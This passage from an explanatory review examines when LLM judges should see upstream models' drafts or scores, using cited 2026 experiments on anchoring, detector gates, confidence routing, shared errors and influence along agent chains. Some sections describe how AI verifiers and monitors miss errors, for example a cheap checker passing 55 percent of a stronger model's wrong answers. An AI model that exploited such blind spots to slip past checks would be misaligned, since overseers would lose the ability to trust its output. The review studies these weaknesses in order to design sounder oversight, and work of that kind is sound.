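On BIRD, withholding everything gains 6.7 points from the wrong drafts (0.613 × 10.9) and loses 8.0 points from the right ones (0.387 × 20.7). On 2WikiMultihopQA, it gains only 0.2 points and loses 22.0.

The paper's text gives b only as a range, from 20.7 to 25.4, and its appendix gives only the total effects. The totals for BIRD and 2WikiMultihopQA match the two ends of the range, but the total for LBMusique implies a b of about 18.9, slightly below it. The 94 percent figure is also uncertain, because only 16 drafts on 2WikiMultihopQA were wrong. If h were 10 points instead of 1.7, the break-even precision would be 72 percent.

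These three benchmarks make withholding look worse than it would with a stronger judge. On all three, gpt-4o-mini judging alone was no more accurate than the upstream model. On HotpotQA, where the judge was clearly stronger, hiding the draft raised its accuracy from 37.0 to 57.4 percent when the draft was wrong (h = 20.4) and lowered it from 96.0 to 90.8 percent when the draft was right (b = 5.2). The break-even precision is therefore about 20 percent, meaning that withholding helps on balance if more than about a fifth of the withheld drafts are wrong. Half the drafts in that run were wrong, so withholding all of them raised accuracy by about 7.6 points.

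The paper concludes that withholding everything does net harm, but doing so would have raised accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations with a stronger judge. A stronger judge gets more answers right without a draft, so right drafts help it less, which lowers b, and wrong drafts can turn more of its right answers into wrong ones, which can raise h.

### Repairing the message instead

Gong and colleagues also tested whether changing the message could protect the judge without hiding it. They compared the original message with four alternatives:

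- the message with a note that it might contain errors
- the message with a warning that named evidence its answer really conflicted with
- the message with a similar warning about an invented conflict
- the upstream reasoning without its final answer

The correct warning helped most, with significant gains on BIRD (p = 0.003) and LBMusique (p = 0.016). The general note and removing the answer helped less, and the invented conflict did not help. The judge evidently used the specific content of the warning rather than just becoming more careful.

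These experiments relied on knowing which drafts were wrong, so they show what a perfect detector could achieve. Writing the correct warning takes even more knowledge, because a system that can identify the evidence against an answer has nearly solved the question. A weak detector could easily pick the wrong conflict, and warnings that named the wrong conflict brought no benefit.

General warnings have also worked poorly in other research. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called each text a revision and gave it an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores than they did without this history. The average fell by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and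 only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from calling the text a revision, not from the earlier score.

In a separate test on company data with human labels, showing the judge a wrong earlier label blocked 48 percent of error corrections and turned 10.18 percent of correct judgments into the wrong label. A warning to disregard the history improved accuracy somewhat in that test, but neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on scores. A random score contains no information about the text, so b is zero and withholding the score loses no information. Real scores from earlier rounds are more informative, but they describe an earlier version of the text, and the judge must assess the current one.

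A warning that works can have the same drawback as withholding everything. Shah and colleagues warned judges that a record was incomplete, and some of the judges seem to have stopped using its correct parts too.

### Using another model to detect errors

Gong and colleagues also tried a gate that had no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each draft along with the judge's evidence and flagged the draft if it rated the conclusion as probably wrong. The judge then answered the flagged questions again without the draft. The table compares the precision the gate needed with the precision it achieved. The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the gate flagged.

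| Benchmark | Drafts flagged | Precision needed | Precision achieved | False alarm rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61 of 150 | 66% | 91.8% | 8.6% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| LBMusique | 37 of 160 | 74% | 81.1% | 7.8% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 20 of 120 | 94% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

The decision rule correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but it predicts their size poorly because it assumes that flagged drafts are typical. For BIRD, it predicts a gain of about 3.4 points, but the actual gain was 6.0. A detector that reads the evidence probably catches the errors that the evidence most clearly refutes, and the judge is also more likely to answer those questions correctly on its own.

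The detector's precision varied mostly because the share of wrong drafts varied. Its false alarm rates were fairly similar, but on 2WikiMultihopQA there were 104 correct drafts and only 16 wrong ones, so 13 false alarms outnumbered 7 correct flags. To reach 94 percent precision while catching the same 7 errors, it would have needed to raise no false alarms. A better upstream model therefore makes gating harder, because it writes fewer wrong drafts and the same false alarm rate then produces lower precision.

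The benefit of withholding itself is uncertain even on BIRD. The gain there was nine questions, and rerunning the same judge on the flagged questions also raised accuracy, to 44.7 percent. On the other two benchmarks, rerunning did at least as well as withholding. Giving the flagged questions to a different model, without the draft, worked best on all three, with accuracies of 49.3, 61.4 and 76.9 percent. A team that can afford Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector should also test it as the judge.

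A detector also misses more errors as the upstream model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked solutions to grade-school math problems. It accepted 12 percent of the wrong solutions from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 percent of those from the 14-billion-parameter version.

Stronger detectors missed far fewer wrong answers but raised more false alarms. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5 percent of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong. These figures imply a precision of about 80 percent, which would be enough for a break-even point like BIRD's but not for one like 2WikiMultihopQA's.

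A gate's own verdicts cannot reveal the errors it misses. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the upstream model on corrections to the answers that the gate, GPT-4o-mini, had rejected. Throughout the experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged about 3 percent of the delivered answers to be wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14 to 32 percent. Estimating q or a gate's precision requires labels from a source other than the gate, such as people, tests or an answer key.

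### Using confidence

A system can use the upstream model's confidence to choose which of two models should judge a case, without showing either model the other's opinion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no text. If Jev's highest probability passes a threshold, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case from the original material without seeing Jev's verdict, so a wrong verdict from Jev can't influence its judgment.

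On 1,610 pairs of responses, with a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31 percent to GPT-6. The system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much. On two new sets of tasks, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send 74 percent of the cases to GPT-6.

Confidence was less useful when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. The chance that a random error had lower confidence than a random correct verdict was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. The threshold also needs local testing. With about 100 labelled cases, choosing the threshold by a cautious lower bound on accuracy instead of the best estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 percent to about 5 percent.

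A gate can also use the judge's own confidence before any message arrives. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, built one mainly to save time. The judge first assigns a probability to each answer option, and if the highest is above a threshold, the system skips the upstream message. To choose the threshold, the researchers run the judge with and without the message on unlabelled questions. Suppose the gate would skip n of these questions and the message changes the answer on k of them. The threshold passes if

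P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k) ≤ 0.001.

If the true rate were 5 percent or more, so few changes would be very unlikely. Even with no changes, meeting this standard takes at least 135 skipped questions, since 0.95¹³⁵ is just under 0.001.

In a three-agent system, the gate skipped the message on 39.9 percent of 2,000 new questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points that the messages added. With a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, it skipped 68.4 percent of messages and kept the whole gain of 2.55 points. The gate failed on GSM8K's mathematics problems because it measured the judge's confidence after the judge had already worked out an answer, and by then the judge was confident about nearly all of them.

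This test checks whether the judge gives the same answer without a message as with it, regardless of whether that answer is right. That makes sense when messages usually help. But if wrong messages often overturn right answers that the judge was confident in, skipping messages will change many answers, the test will fail, and the system will keep sharing the harmful messages. The messages in most of these experiments were relatively safe because the upstream model gave background knowledge rather than an answer.

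The same study suggests a way to check for this with few labels. The message can affect accuracy only on questions where it changes the answer, so a team needs to label only those. For three of six kinds of helpful message, 7 to 12 labels were enough to show that skipping the message would lower accuracy by at most one point.

### Using the judge's own first verdict

Having the judge answer before it sees the draft did not stop overrides in the hand-off experiments. On the questions that Gemini flagged, it did not do significantly better or worse than hiding the draft. But it leaves a record of the judge's own answer, which a program can compare with the upstream answer.

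If the judge and the upstream model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the program always keeps the judge's answer, the result is the same as withholding every message. Comparing the answers helps only if another source, such as a test, a database lookup or a person, can settle the disagreement.

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried a version of this in a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. The judge originally saw a risk score from another model. In the new design it saw no scores, and the system sent a case to a person if the judge disagreed with a separate rule or cited regulations that didn't support its verdict.

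With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, all 8 illicit transactions in the test reached a person, up from 45 percent under the old design, but so did 73 percent of the 80 legitimate ones, up from 57 percent. Llama 3.1 8B flagged every case when it didn't have the score, so all of them reached a person. This kind of gate depends on a judge that can assess the case alone.

### Why withholding does not make judges independent

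Hiding a conclusion from the judge does not remove its influence on the evidence. In the Bitcoin system, another agent gathered the evidence while it could see the risk scores. Chaughule and colleagues found that even with the scores hidden, a classifier could use this evidence to tell high-scoring legitimate transactions from low-scoring ones with an AUC of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. The best clues included how many wallets the agent had looked up and whether it had reached its step limit.

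Qwen had no access to the scores, but it flagged 72 percent of the legitimate transactions with high scores and 37 percent of those with low scores. To keep a judge independent of a score, designers therefore also have to hide the score from whatever gathers the judge's evidence.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* measured how much of a source's influence remains after the source is gone. The researchers arranged GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in chains of three agents, and each agent judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese politician. Every agent saw the same official evidence and passed its position and reasons to the next. The first agent also saw ten real social media comments, most of which favoured recall.

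The comments moved the first agent's position by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The second and third agents never saw the comments, but their positions still moved by 0.105 and 0.078. After two hand-offs, 46 percent of the original shift remained.

Withholding the comments explains only part of that fall. The shift also shrank when every agent could read them, and the later agents' average shift was then only 0.032 larger (about 0.12 instead of 0.09). Much of the reduction seems to have come from agents returning to their own reading of the evidence. The recall question has no agreed right answer, so the study measures influence but not accuracy.

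A filter that searched for claims from the comments would have missed most of this influence. Only 4.9 percent of the first agents' written reasons repeated such a claim, and the agents whose reasons repeated none still moved by 0.147.

Two models can also make the same mistake when neither sees the other's output. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared how Jev and three fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rated essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the other three models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 judgments, or 96.0 percent, without seeing Jev's verdicts. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3 percent. For a second model of Jev's type, the observed and expected figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

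Some of these errors may be defensible. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The criteria given to the models may also have left out conventions that the raters followed. But more expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many of Jev's errors (94.8 percent), so greater ability did little to reduce the overlap.

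A second judge adds less when it makes the same errors as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the three fast models. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, these systems beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. This is consistent with *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where the main benefit was also lower cost.

Shared errors also make agreement between the two models less reassuring. Suppose again that the judge is right on 90 of 100 cases and the upstream model is right on 60, this time with yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, sending every disagreement to a perfect reviewer would fix 6 of the judge's 10 errors. If the upstream model shares 9 of those 10 errors, the reviewer can fix only 1. The two models would then agree on 68 cases and be wrong on 9 of them.

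Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The number of effectively independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The test deliberately included many sentences that people also disagree about, so the correlation may be lower on clearer tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent.

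Shared errors also lower h, because withholding a wrong message cannot help a judge that would have made the same mistake alone. This probably affected the BIRD results, where gpt-4o-mini judged its own drafts. On the 92 questions with a wrong draft, its accuracy rose by 10.9 points when it no longer saw the draft. Gong and colleagues gave the same questions, without the drafts, to four other models with about the same overall accuracy on BIRD. These models scored 9.8 to 17.4 points higher than gpt-4o-mini had with the drafts, and for three of the four the difference was more than 10.9 points.

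### When to share the analysis

Sharing makes most sense when the judge could not do the task alone. It then has few right answers to lose, so h is small, and any right message is valuable, so b is large. Withholding drafts from such a judge would be a mistake even if many of them were wrong. When gpt-4o-mini had no evidence of its own, it answered 14.2 percent of the DROP questions correctly without the draft and 86.0 percent with it. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the draft raised its accuracy from 25.7 to 72.3 percent.

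The upstream model may also have information that the judge lacks. In one test by Li, Yang and colleagues, only the upstream model was given the scientific fact behind each question. Its messages raised the judge's accuracy on new questions from 83.1 to 91.1 percent. A gate that skipped three quarters of the messages still kept 6.6 of the 8.1 points gained. Where possible, passing on the fact itself would be safer than passing on a weaker model's account of it.

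If the judge cannot interpret the raw material, following the upstream model may be sensible, but the judge then adds little. Chaughule and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to judge real Bitcoin transactions, which were described by anonymous features with no readable meaning. When they changed only the risk score from 0.1 to 0.9, the judge changed its verdict on every transaction under the system's usual prompt. The detector that produced the scores was fairly accurate, so the judge had a reason to follow it, but treating the judge's verdict as a second opinion would have meant counting the detector's score twice.

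A judge has to see the reasoning it is assessing. A separate reviewer's opinion of that reasoning is still upstream analysis, so the rule on withholding applies to it.

Specific claims, like the faults named in a critique, are also worth sharing if they are easy to check. But a judge may not check them. Some judges in the critique experiments checked less of the work themselves once they had a critic's opinion, so it is safer for the pipeline to run the check automatically. For example, if an upstream model reports that a database query lists some customers twice, the pipeline can run the query and give the judge the rows it returns.
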